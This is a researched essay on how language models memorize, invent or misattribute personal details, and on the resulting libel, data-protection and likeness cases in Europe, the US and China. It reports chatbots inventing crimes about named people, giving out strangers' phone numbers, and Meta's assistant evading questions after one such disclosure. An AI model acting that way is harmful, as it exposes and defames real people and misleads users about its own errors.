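Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models hold no personal data. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) summarizes the authority's reasoning that a model contains no full sentences about anyone, and that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations no longer connected to particular people. Staufer reports that the Danish authority took a similar view.

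The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024. In Staufer's summary, the Board holds that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A company must assess whether anyone could extract personal data by means reasonably likely to be used, and the answer can differ between models.

Cooper and Grimmelmann go further than the Board on the technical question, though their subject is US copyright law. They argue that memorized data is in the model whether or not anyone extracts it. They were answering critics such as the economist Tyler Cowen, who had mocked a newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI by saying that a toothpick also contains every article, if you measure it in exactly the right way and translate the result into text. But in the toothpick's case, all the information comes from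 the person measuring.

The extraction studies can test this comparison. When a prompt already contains nearly all of a phone number, as in many of Luo and colleagues' successful cases, the model is rather like the toothpick. But when GPT-J continues a blank email header with hundreds of real addresses, the information must have come from the weights, because the header contains no addresses. Hamburg is right that nobody can open the weights and read a sentence about the nurse, but an encrypted file can't be read that way either, and it still contains information.

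Some researchers accept these facts but avoid saying that a model "contains" its training data. Borkar and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, write that the model has memorized attributes of the data that sometimes allow it to generate the data again, and that they don't mean it holds a copy. The distinction makes little difference to a person whose number the model repeats, but it could matter a great deal in court, because a right to erasure applies only if there is data to erase.

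ICLE would hold companies responsible only for what a model discloses in its output, which would make the question irrelevant. Its brief argues that US privacy law mostly works this way already, since liability usually depends on disclosing or misusing information, or failing to protect it. It adds that memorization of personal details is rare and mostly affects people with large digital footprints. The repetition figures broadly support that last point. Unlike a rule about the model's contents, a rule about outputs would also cover details that came from a search.

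The weakness of such a rule is that the nurse has no claim until the model has output her number, and she may never learn that it did. If the developer has published the weights, a ruling after the first disclosure can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. The Board's test suits published models better because it applies before release.

However, that test depends on how hard the company tries. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced more than twice as many addresses after the trivia training, and a small company or a determined individual could easily do that training. A developer who tests only the released version could honestly report a low risk and still be wrong about what others can extract from the model.

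## What happens when an invented name, number or accusation fits a real person?

A language model can give out a stranger's phone number without having memorized it. Models invented most of the numbers they wrote in the Enron tests, and an invented number may already belong to somebody. An invented name may also match a real person's, and whatever the model says about the invented person may then be taken to describe the real one.

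### Filling a gap with a plausible detail

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the WhatsApp number of a small pharmacy, and that number was rare or absent in the training data. The model can still write digits in the right format, and the result looks just like a number it learned in training. Developers do train models to answer "I don't know" instead, but many of the tests they use to compare models give that answer no more credit than a wrong one, which favours guessing.

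Whether an invented number rings somebody depends on how full the range is:

*p* = (numbers in use) / (numbers in the range).

Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and most start with a 6. There are 100 million possible numbers that start with a 6, and Spain has about 60 million mobile lines. If 50 million of those lines use numbers starting with a 6, calling a random number in this format would reach a stranger half the time. With five random numbers, the chance of reaching at least one stranger is 97%. The chance of reaching one particular person is only one in 100 million per number.

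Invented names match real people even more easily. If first names and surnames were independent, the expected number of people with a given full name would be the population times the share with that first name times the share with that surname. In the United States, roughly one person in 70 is called James and one in 140 Smith, so among 340 million people there should be about 35,000 James Smiths. About three people would share even a distinctive-sounding name that combines a first name held by one person in 5,000 with a surname held by one in 20,000. Extra details reduce the number of matches. A town of 100,000 would have about ten James Smiths, and perhaps only one of them is a dentist.

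### Wrong numbers

In June 2025 Barry Smethurst, a record shop worker in the UK, asked WhatsApp's AI assistant for a train company's phone number after his train failed to arrive. It gave him the number of James Gray, a property executive, according to *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man's number is a company*. When Smethurst asked why, the assistant said it shouldn't have shared the number, then avoided further questions. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) classes the episode as an AI incident.

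Meta replied that the number was already public, since Gray had posted it on a website, and that its first five digits matched the real helpline's. The matching digits suggest that the model started the helpline's number correctly and guessed the rest. But most people's mobile numbers aren't on the web, so a guess at the last six digits would probably have produced a number that wasn't online. Recall or a web search seems at least as good an explanation.

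In a newer case that is harder to explain, Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, got at least eight misdirected calls and messages between August and October 2026. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, reports that the first came from a woman demanding a refund from an online pharmacy. She apologized and sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave Fernando's number as the pharmacy's. Others wanted a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes or a car wash. A Russian cook looking for restaurant work had got the number from ChatGPT. One woman wrote about a gynaecological treatment and included her name and photograph, so the mistake also exposed her private information to Fernando.

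Evenly random digits can't plausibly explain this. Suppose people in Spain contacted 10 million invented mobile numbers in those three months, which is surely far more than they did. Each number in the range would then get 0.1 contacts on average, and the chance of a particular number getting eight is about 0.1⁸/8!, or two in ten trillion. The chance of this happening to *any* of 50 million people is still only about 1 in 90,000. Fernando could not trace every contact to an AI, but the number clearly came up more often than chance would explain.

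Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) gives two experts' explanations. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may once have appeared on business pages that ended up in training data. Fernando has had it only since 2021, so it may have had an earlier owner. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggests that the models may have made it up, because they generate digits unevenly and can repeat the same sequence. Google also called it a possible hallucination, and an ordinary search for the number found nothing. A placeholder number copied across many small businesses' websites would explain the link to a pharmacy, a clinic and a bicycle shop better than a single previous owner would, but nobody has reported finding such a placeholder.

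Sometimes a model gives a real detail that belongs to a different person or company with the same name. According to Secret Lab's *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend*, staff at CBA, an Australian bank, used ChatGPT to find a chair maker's phone number for a customer. They gave out the number of a director of Secret Lab, an unrelated company with the same name. The director was also a CBA customer, and the bank had its own records of them. The person who received the number had no reason to suspect that it came from a chatbot, since a bank employee had provided it.

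There is no good estimate of how often invented details match real people. In *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive tested seven models with 178 prompts about brands. It counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match the brand's customer service page, so some "wrong" numbers may have reached another department of the right company. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the agency puts overall accuracy at 64% but the worst model's accuracy at 68%. It doesn't report how many numbers belonged to private individuals.

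### Accusations against someone the user named

A false accusation is much less a matter of chance when the user has typed the person's name, because the model is then describing a real person with too little information.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It answered that Holmen had murdered two sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but Euronews (2025) reports that the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town were correct. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that nobody has established where these details came from. It is possible but unlikely that ChatGPT guessed them all by chance. The true details also made the story more dangerous, because a neighbour who checked them would have found them correct.

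Other accusations seem to be true of somebody else. James Keene, whose work as an undercover informant in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that the summaries said, among other things, that he is serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. That fits Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer Keene was sent to befriend, so the software probably confused the two men. Google allegedly cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but Keene says the article contained no such claim.

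Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024, so it did not rule on whether confusing two people with similar names is libel.

### Artemus Jones and the law of accidental libel

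English courts faced this question long before chatbots. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle* printed a humorous sketch about English visitors to Dieppe. One was Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham who was there with a woman who was not his wife. The writer had meant to invent an absurd name. A barrister called Thomas Artemus Jones, who was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, sued, and friends testified that they had thought the article was about him. The jury awarded him £1,750.

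The House of Lords upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones*, reported in 1910. It held that libel depends on what reasonable readers who know the claimant would understand, and that the writer's intention is no defence. Jones had once contributed to the same newspaper, so someone there might have remembered the name. But Jones's lawyers accepted that the writer and editor had not been thinking of Jones, and the court treated the resemblance as a coincidence.

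*Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940) extended the rule. The newspaper had correctly reported the bigamy conviction of Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old from Camberwell in London. Another Harold Newstead of about the same age worked there as a hairdresser, and the court held that a statement true of one man could libel the other. The jury awarded him one farthing in damages, the smallest coin in use. Keene's and Battle's complaints are closer to this case than to Jones's, though the newspaper's report was at least true of the man it meant.

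Courts and legislatures have since softened the rule. Under the Defamation Act 1996, an English publisher who had no reason to know that a statement referred to the claimant can offer a correction, an apology and compensation, and can use the offer as a defence if the claimant refuses it. In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), a judge declined to hold a newspaper strictly liable to a woman who looked like the model in an advertisement it had published for a pornographic website, because no publisher could check a photograph against everyone it might resemble. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that states may not impose libel liability without some fault, such as carelessness, at least where the subject is of public concern.

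The familiar notice that all characters are fictitious comes from a different sort of case. In 1932 MGM released *Rasputin and the Empress*, in which Rasputin rapes or seduces a Princess Natasha. Princess Irina Youssoupoff, whose husband had helped to kill the real Rasputin, sued in London, and the jury awarded her £25,000, which the Court of Appeal upheld in 1934. MGM had changed the names but opened the film with a statement that a few of the characters were still alive. Studios then began stating that any resemblance to real people was coincidental.

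Such a notice can affect what reasonable readers believe. If the Dieppe sketch had appeared in a book of stories with that notice at the front, more of Jones's friends might have thought the name was a coincidence. The notice helps far less when the author did draw on a real person. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California court upheld a psychologist's libel award against a novelist who had attended one of his nude therapy sessions and then written about a therapist with a different name and appearance. Readers could still recognize the source even though the book was labelled a novel. The notice also doesn't stop readers from calling a phone number in a story that belongs to a real person.

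A chatbot's standard warning resembles this notice, but it says that some of the answer may be wrong, whereas the notice says that none of the story is about anyone real. The notice would fit if a user asked for a short story and the villain turned out to have a namesake. It wouldn't fit Holmen's question, because he had asked for facts about a real person.

### What courts have done with chatbots

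*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first American chatbot libel suit to reach judgment. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and Riehl had not mentioned him. But ChatGPT probably did not choose the name purely at random, because Walters was well known in the gun-rights movement.

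A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, on several grounds. Riehl had seen the warnings and soon established that the story was false, so no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken it as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Because Walters was a public figure, the case also required proof of "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Walters could not prove this, and the error had not caused any loss. A company could lose a similar case if even a few of these facts were different.

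Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. They had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but there was no such suit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the resulting case, *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company does not seem to be a public figure and has evidence of losses. Wolf River says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and has since estimated its total damages at $110–210 million. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had explained that the statements were false. In January 2026 a federal judge returned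 the suit to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it, so no court had yet ruled on the libel claim.

Robby Starbuck first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed Starbuck at the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) describes that suit as settled. Starbuck's second suit, against Google, concerns statements that Starbuck had committed sexual assault and other crimes. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). The suit can therefore continue, but Starbuck has not yet proved anything.

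Starbuck will probably have to prove actual malice, and part of his proposed proof is the chatbot's own output. According to Claims Journal, he alleges that Google deliberately built in a bias against him and that its own AI admitted this. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines the idea of using a chatbot's statements as evidence against its maker. Such evidence looks weak, because a model that invents crimes when asked about a person can just as easily invent a confession about its programming.

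Ignored complaints are better evidence of fault, because a company that has received a correction can no longer say it didn't know. Keene alleges that Google kept making false statements into late September 2026, long after Keene reported them. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of Keene's suit proceed earlier that month, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14.

In May 2026 a German court, the Munich Regional Court, went further than any of these when it issued a preliminary injunction against Google at the request of two publishing companies. When users searched for either company's name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the AI Overview began by confirming the suspicion. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, the software had confused the publishers with other firms. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews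 defamation* reports that the court treated the summary as Google's own statement, partly because some of its claims appeared in none of the linked pages. The court reasoned that nobody would be answerable for those claims if Google were only an intermediary. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

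### Should a warning defeat the claim?

In January 2026, Google told a federal judge in Chicago that its AI Overviews could not have defamed a man because, given their disclaimers, ordinary users would not take them as fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). The Georgia court had accepted a similar argument from OpenAI. The argument has some merit, since libel depends on what a reasonable reader would understand, and a reader who has been told that a tool makes things up should be warier than a newspaper reader.

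A general warning doesn't show users which answers are wrong. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's statements about people's criminal records are true, and all of them carry the same warning. A user who takes the warning seriously should still think that any given accusation is 90% likely to be true, which is enough reason to cancel a contract or turn down a tenant. The company could only make users disbelieve the false 10% by making them disbelieve everything, and then few people would use the product.

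The Munich judges rejected the warning for a related reason. They compared users of AI Overviews to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, and said they have little reason to check the links under an answer that looks complete. In the judges' view, an author isn't excused just because readers could have found the error through further research. The Wolf River customer cancelled despite the chief executive's denial, which suggests that the judges were right about at least some readers.

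So a warning seems best treated as evidence about a particular reader. Riehl knew the tool's limits, had the real lawsuit to compare and didn't believe the story for long. The warning probably helped, though the real document may have helped more. A homeowner comparing solar contractors has no such knowledge or document. A warning also doesn't protect Fernando, because the pharmacy's customer was the one who read it.

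### The duty to be accurate

Libel law would not have helped Holmen much. A libel claim requires that someone other than the claimant saw the statement, and Holmen was the one who had asked. European data protection law has no such requirement. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and obliges organizations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose for which they use it.

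The privacy group noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust its model, and to impose a fine, which can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, noyb responded to the warning under ChatGPT's answers by arguing that a company can't spread false information and add a small disclaimer that all of it may be untrue.

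In May 2024 a task force of the European Data Protection Board reported that warning users that ChatGPT is unreliable is useful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. The UK regulator puts more weight on what a model is used for. In its view, a model that helps game designers write plots need not be accurate about anyone, but one that people use as a source of facts must be. Under that approach, a company could reduce its duty by limiting the uses it offers the model for, but it could hardly do so while selling the model as a way to look things up.

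Enforcement has been slow. Italy's authority cited inaccurate answers when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and it made OpenAI let people have false information about them corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible. In 2024 noyb had already complained in Austria about a public figure's wrong date of birth, after OpenAI said it could block the date but not correct it. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) noted that a Polish investigation open since September 2023 had produced no decision. There seems to be no published decision on Holmen's complaint either.

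An invented crime is hard to correct partly because, like an inferred detail, it may have no stored record to change. OpenAI could still change the model's output by further training or by blocking the name, but blocking would also remove true information about Holmen and anyone else with that name.

Petrini says that Fernando can use the GDPR to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number. The number is Fernando's, but the models wrongly give it out for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and possibly other businesses that users ask about. Correcting these errors one by one would be hopeless, so the only useful remedy is for the companies to stop their models from giving out the number at all.

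## What have courts decided when a generated face or voice is called a coincidence?

A company that publishes a stranger's face can argue that nobody had that person in mind, as the *Sunday Chronicle* did about Artemus Jones. Chinese courts have begun to rule on this defense for generated faces, and have rejected it where viewers recognized the person. Most of the disputes concern AI short dramas, which are soap operas that studios make with image and video models and release in episodes a few minutes long.

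### *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*

In March 2026 two people recognized themselves as villains in *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, a drama on Hongguo, the short-drama app of TikTok's parent company ByteDance. One was a model who posts as Qihai. RTÉ's *'Clearly me'*, which calls her Christine Li, reports that her character slapped women and mistreated animals. The other was a stylist of traditional Chinese clothing who goes by Baicai. The character resembling Baicai was greedy and lecherous. *My face turned into raw material without consent* (Park, 2026) reports that the drama had more than 40 million views by the end of March.

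Chance is a poor explanation here. Qihai recognized a particular set of photographs she had posted two years earlier, and Baicai said his character wore the same clothes, accessories and make-up as in his own pictures. A model might produce one similar face by chance, but it is unlikely to match the outfit too, and then do the same for a second person in the same drama.

The drama ran for several more days after the complaints, while someone quietly replaced the two characters. Hongguo then took it down and barred the studio from uploading for 15 days. Baicai settled before trial, but Qihai sued. According to 市象, Hongguo's operator argued at the hearing that it only hosts videos, has too many to check, and could not have been expected to recognize someone as little known as Qihai. The court had not ruled by late November.

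The argument about Qihai's fame may help the operator show that it was not careless, but it does not affect whether the face is hers. The people who can judge that are those who know her, and her fans told her about the drama.

Qihai says her followers still find lookalikes every few days. China National Radio reports that these newer faces share her proportions and moles but differ in small details. She suspects that AI models have now been trained on her photographs, so that anyone who asks for "a model with a mole on her face" may get some version of her. She could be right, but AI dramas reuse the same few regular faces, and followers looking for a woman with a mole will find many. Nobody has published a test that would show which explanation is correct.

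### Faces that drift

Some producers say they get celebrity faces without asking for them. Ziming, the producer whose team received warnings despite owning its portrait rights, showed 市象 several shots in which the male lead had come to look almost identical to the actor Xiao Zhan. Neither the prompts nor the reference pictures had anything to do with Xiao.

Studios usually fix a character's face with a reference sheet that shows it from the front, side and back. Ziming says the model relies less on this sheet when the light changes, a hand covers the face or the script calls for a complicated expression, and that it then fills in the face from whatever film images best fit the prompt. A prompt guide for ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 confirms part of this. It lists faces that change mid-video as a typical fault and attributes them to mixed-up reference pictures and faces that are too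 small in the frame. The guide doesn't explain where the new face comes from, so the claim about film images remains a producer's theory.

The theory is plausible, though. A viewer quoted by Beijing Daily complained that one character's face and voice kept turning into those of the actress Yu Shuxin. If that is accurate, chance is unlikely to have produced both resemblances.

"Coincidence" therefore has two meanings in these disputes. A producer may mean that nobody at the studio asked for the actor's likeness, or that the model never learned from the actor's pictures. Ziming could truthfully claim the first. The second is much less likely for a film star, whose face appears in so many photographs and film frames that output drifting towards it is probably identity leakage.

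Ziming's team now pays ordinary people for the right to use their faces as references. A licence costs between a few hundred and about a thousand yuan per drama, and a drama's typical budget is 30,000 to 50,000 yuan. The warnings have become much rarer but haven't stopped. Other producers look for licensed faces that happen to resemble a star, and middlemen charge more for those. A platform employee advised Ziming against this, presumably because a lookalike can sign away only their own rights.

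### Feng and the studio

Feng, the advertising actress who believes an AI drama used her face, has less evidence than Qihai had. On July 24, 2026, she came across a heroine whose mouth, nose, ears and jaw looked like her own. She said that in one scene a few strands of hair lay across the heroine's face at the same angle as in a portrait she had posted two years earlier. She also discovered that a studio employee was among her WeChat contacts and could have seen that portrait.

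According to 华龙网, the studio's employee said that the company had several hundred artists, most of whom had licensed their faces for AI, and did not need a stranger's. The woman who generated the character said that she did not know Feng and had never seen her posts. When Feng asked for the original prompts, the studio refused and sent two digital copyright certificates. Feng objected, correctly, that the certificates show who owns the character but not how its face was made.

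The studio calls its workflow confidential but says it showed it to the video platform, which found no infringement. The studio then sued Feng for harming its reputation, and from August 14 released new episodes in which the heroine had a different face. By August 28 Feng had received notice of the lawsuit but no records.

The WeChat contact is weak evidence, because Feng knows many people in the media and could probably have found somebody at most studios. A match in the hair would be much stronger evidence, since a chance double would not have the same few strands falling the same way, but someone would have to overlay the two pictures to check. The change of face proves little, because the studio says it dropped the old face to escape the controversy. All of this would matter less if somebody independent read the workflow. At the end of August, only the studio and the platform had seen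 it, and the person being sued had not.

### What Hongguo's figures count

Hongguo says that by October 2026 it had blocked, removed or altered 43,992 works with suspected likeness problems, and that its own checks caught 99% of them in advance. 观察者网's *红果短剧：针对肖像侵权问题开展专项治理* (2026) gives the company's notice in full. In August Hongguo released a free tool that lets producers check their material before publishing. By mid-November the tool had checked nearly 800,000 items and blocked more than 90,000, about one in nine.

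These 43,992 works are only suspected cases, and an essay in Zhejiang Daily warns against treating them all as illegal. Ziming's experience shows why. A single frame can trigger a warning, after which a platform employee asks whether the team holds the rights and decides whether the resemblance is strong enough to require changes. No court is involved, and the studio may have a licence.

Complaints give a rough idea of how often a suspicion is justified. Since April, Hongguo has handled more than 1,500 complaints and found a fairly clear infringement in about 60%, leaving some 600 that were doubtful or unfounded. The automatic checks may be more or less accurate, but the notice gives no error rate for them. DoNews' *85花顶流硬刚“短剧一哥”，红果遭遇肖像权大考* reports that an earlier sweep of 15,000 works found 670 violations, or 4.5%, but that sweep covered the misuse of any kind of material.

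Hongguo also doesn't distinguish between faces that a producer swapped in on purpose, faces that a model unintentionally reproduced from its training data, and chance resemblances to people who weren't in that data. Its notice says that some creators blend faces or alter the original portraits, which defeats part of the screening. So the total probably includes a good deal of deliberate copying and can't be used to estimate how common coincidences are.

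### The Beijing ruling

The clearest test of the claim of coincidence is a case that the Beijing Internet Court decided in an actress's favor (Cao, 2026, *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute*). She had found her face on a character in two segments of a 44-episode drama, and she sued the production company and the company whose video platform carried the drama.

The production company said it had entered no prompts about her and that the resemblance was a statistically probable coincidence. It also argued that she had suffered no harm because it had quickly removed the segment when she complained. The platform company said it had legally acquired the distribution rights and had no part in making the drama. The court ruled against both companies and ordered them to apologize publicly on their platforms and compensate her.

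The court decided whether the face was hers by asking whether the public could recognize her in it. Small differences did not matter. The judge relied on the strong resemblance and on comments in which viewers had named her. Intent is not part of this test, so the face would have counted as her likeness even if the company had proved that the resemblance was a coincidence.

Intention matters for the separate question of whether the company was at fault. Technical problems kept the company from demonstrating how it had made the face, and accounts differ on what the court concluded from that. Cao reports that the failure left the company's claims unsupported. But Zhao Zhanling, a researcher at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China National Radio that the court had asked the company to reproduce the process on the spot, and had presumed an intention to infringe when it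 could not. If the court only rejected the company's explanation, the actress would still have to prove fault, whereas a presumption would supply proof of intent.

市象 describes a very similar ruling in favour of the actress Dilraba, which it attributes to the Hangzhou Internet Court. In this case the company did submit a record of its process. It had used a language model to write an English prompt for a beautiful female reporter, generated a batch of faces from the prompt, and swapped one of them onto the actress in the drama. The court still ruled against the company, because the face closely resembled Dilraba's and the public had recognized her. The two reports are similar enough that they may describe the same case, with one naming the wrong court. If the cases are separate, Dilraba's is the harsher ruling, because the company lost despite documenting a process that never mentioned her.

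The producer's claim of coincidence isn't absurd. At the 2.1% rate from Suchow and Gürkan's celebrity test, a batch of 50 faces has about a 65% chance of containing at least one strong celebrity match (1 − 0.979⁵⁰ ≈ 0.65). The person who picks from the batch may also choose a face because it seems familiar, without noticing whose it is. But 65% is the chance of a match with any celebrity, and the chance of a match with one particular actress is far lower.

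The platform company lost because it had not reviewed what it showed. The same reasoning could count against Hongguo in Qihai's case, although Hongguo can argue that hosting thousands of uploads differs from acquiring the rights to a drama.

### Likeness without use, and use without likeness

Two older Beijing cases show what the recognizability test covers. Both are among eight example cases the court published in September 2025. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes all eight in English.

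In one case, a software company built a text-to-speech voice from a recording by a voice actor called Yin, supplied by the media company that owned the recording. The court held that a synthetic voice is protected if the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Owning the recording did not give the media company the right to license Yin's voice for AI.

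In Yin's case, a third company had bought the finished voice and used it unaltered in its own product. The court found that this company was not at fault and owed no damages, but still required it to apologize in writing. The ruling bears on the plea of coincidence because it shows that a company that did no copying can owe no damages and still have to apologize for the resemblance.

The court in the other case reached the opposite result on likeness. A company had turned a costume blogger's videos into templates for a face-swapping app, replacing the blogger's face with another but keeping the make-up, clothes and camera movements. The court held that the company had not infringed the blogger's portrait right, because viewers would now recognize somebody else. But it also found that the company had processed the blogger's personal information without consent, and ordered it to apologize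 and pay for the emotional distress.

That second case matters for blended faces, where a studio may feed a hundred people's photographs into a character and produce a face in which none of them is recognizable. Huang Yinxu, a law professor at Renmin University, told China National Radio that a thorough blend may well fall outside portrait law. A columnist quoted by Park wants courts to trace the source material and ask whether the production process was lawful, rather than focus on whether people can identify the face. This would help people whose photographs went into a blend. But it would also clear a producer whose result was a coincidence, so a person who resembled the face but whose photographs weren't used would have no remedy while it stayed on screen. Courts could apply both tests, since they address different wrongs.

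### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On September 7, 2026, China's highest court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). The guidance makes no new law but carries great weight in practice, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

Article 4 supports people who sue over a recognizable digital image or synthetic voice, but its wording fits coincidences badly. The part about faces applies to someone who uses AI to process a person's name or likeness without consent and thereby generates a recognizable image. The part about voices applies to someone who trains AI on a person's voice and imitates it. Someone whose data was used in training can fit these descriptions, but an outsider cannot, because nobody processed anything of theirs.

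Article 4 doesn't declare coincidences lawful, and the judge in Beijing relied on the Civil Code, which the guidance leaves in place. A court could read Article 4 as describing the usual case or as requiring that the claimant's face or voice was actually used. Under the stricter reading, nearly every dispute would depend on who has to prove the use.

Under Article 3, someone is liable for harm done with AI only if they were at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Zhao explains that the claimant generally has to prove fault. Courts should weigh how transparent the technology was, what precautions the developer or provider took, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

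The court set a different rule for copyright. The owner of a work need only show that the AI generated the disputed output and that it is substantially similar to the work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence about the training data, the training process and how the model runs. According to 孟 (2026), in *最高法发布重要《意见》*, Li Jian, the judge who heads the court's intellectual property division, explained that AI is complex and opaque, and that nobody else can obtain this evidence. One expert told Yicai that this was the most far-reaching part of the rules on intellectual property.

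Li's reason applies equally to faces, but the article on likeness contains no such rule. Photographers can therefore make a developer disclose its records about their pictures, while the people in those pictures may have to prove their case without those records.

*技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (人民法院报, 2026) mentions the difficulty of gathering proof among the court's reasons for Article 8, which covers injunctions to protect personality rights. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) gives the example of a victim of AI-made sexual rumours, who can ask a court to stop the user and to order the platform and the AI provider to act before the damage spreads. An injunction saves time, but the victim still has to bring evidence.

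Under Article 7, a company whose AI generates harmful content by itself becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after the person affected sends a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity. This rule suits coincidences fairly well, because a company can't know whom a face resembles until somebody complains.

The best-known pending case, brought by the actress Zhao Liying, may clarify some of this. She is suing Hongguo's operator, a related ByteDance company and one individual, seeking removal of the disputed dramas, a published apology, damages and her costs. A Beijing district court heard the case online on November 10, 2026, and had not ruled by November 23. 凤凰网科技's *赵丽颖把红果短剧告了，抖音关联公司也成被告* (2026) cautions that no public court document confirms the reports that producers blended or swapped in her face.

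### American law

American courts first approached this question in cases of deliberate imitation. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) a federal appeals court held that a company wrongs a singer when it deliberately imitates her widely known, distinctive voice to sell a product. Midler won under judge-made law, because California's likeness statute protected only her actual voice.

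*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further on recognizability. Samsung had run an advertisement showing a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Nobody could mistake the robot for the show's hostess, Vanna White, and the court agreed that it was not her "likeness" under the statute. The court still let her sue, because viewers knew whom Samsung meant. A Chinese court that concentrated on facial features might well have decided the case the other way.

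Neither case shows how a court should rule when nobody intended a resemblance. California's statute requires a knowing use, but mistake is no defence to the judge-made right, as a California appeals court noted in 1983 in a suit by Clint Eastwood. The newspaper Eastwood sued, however, had printed his own name and photograph. A company that wrongly believes it has permission to use someone's picture has still used that person's picture, unlike a company that generates a face resembling someone it has never heard of.

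The dispute over OpenAI's voice "Sky" shows how unclear the facts can be. Scarlett Johansson said she had refused when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked her to voice ChatGPT in 2023. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice that many listeners took for hers, and Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which she plays an AI. OpenAI said the voice was another actress's natural speaking voice and withdrew Sky within days. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had hired this actress months before it approached Johansson, and that the casting call did not mention Johansson.

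NPR then asked a university speech laboratory to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses. The software rated Johansson as more similar to Sky than 98% of them, which leaves about a dozen who were at least as close. It often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar than Johansson. The voice alone would support a claim by any of these actresses. Johansson's case would have depended on the invitations and the one-word post, but OpenAI withdrew the voice before any court could consider them.

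David Greene has no invitation or post to use as evidence. Under *Midler* he would have to show that Google set out to imitate him or that it used his recordings, and Google says it paid an actor. The judge's refusal to throw out the claims early matters because American claimants can usually demand the other side's relevant documents before trial. Here those could include the casting instructions, the actor's recordings and a list of the training data. If they support Google's account, Greene's case will be weak even though the resemblance is real.

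The NO FAKES bill, as introduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right against unauthorized digital replicas. A person would be liable for publishing one only if they actually knew it was an unauthorized replica or wilfully avoided finding out. A notice from the person depicted can supply this knowledge. A marketer who had never heard of the nurse would therefore owe her nothing for the days the poster was up before she complained. The bill also requires a replica to be readily identifiable as a particular individual's voice or likeness, which would be harder for an ordinary person to prove than for a star.

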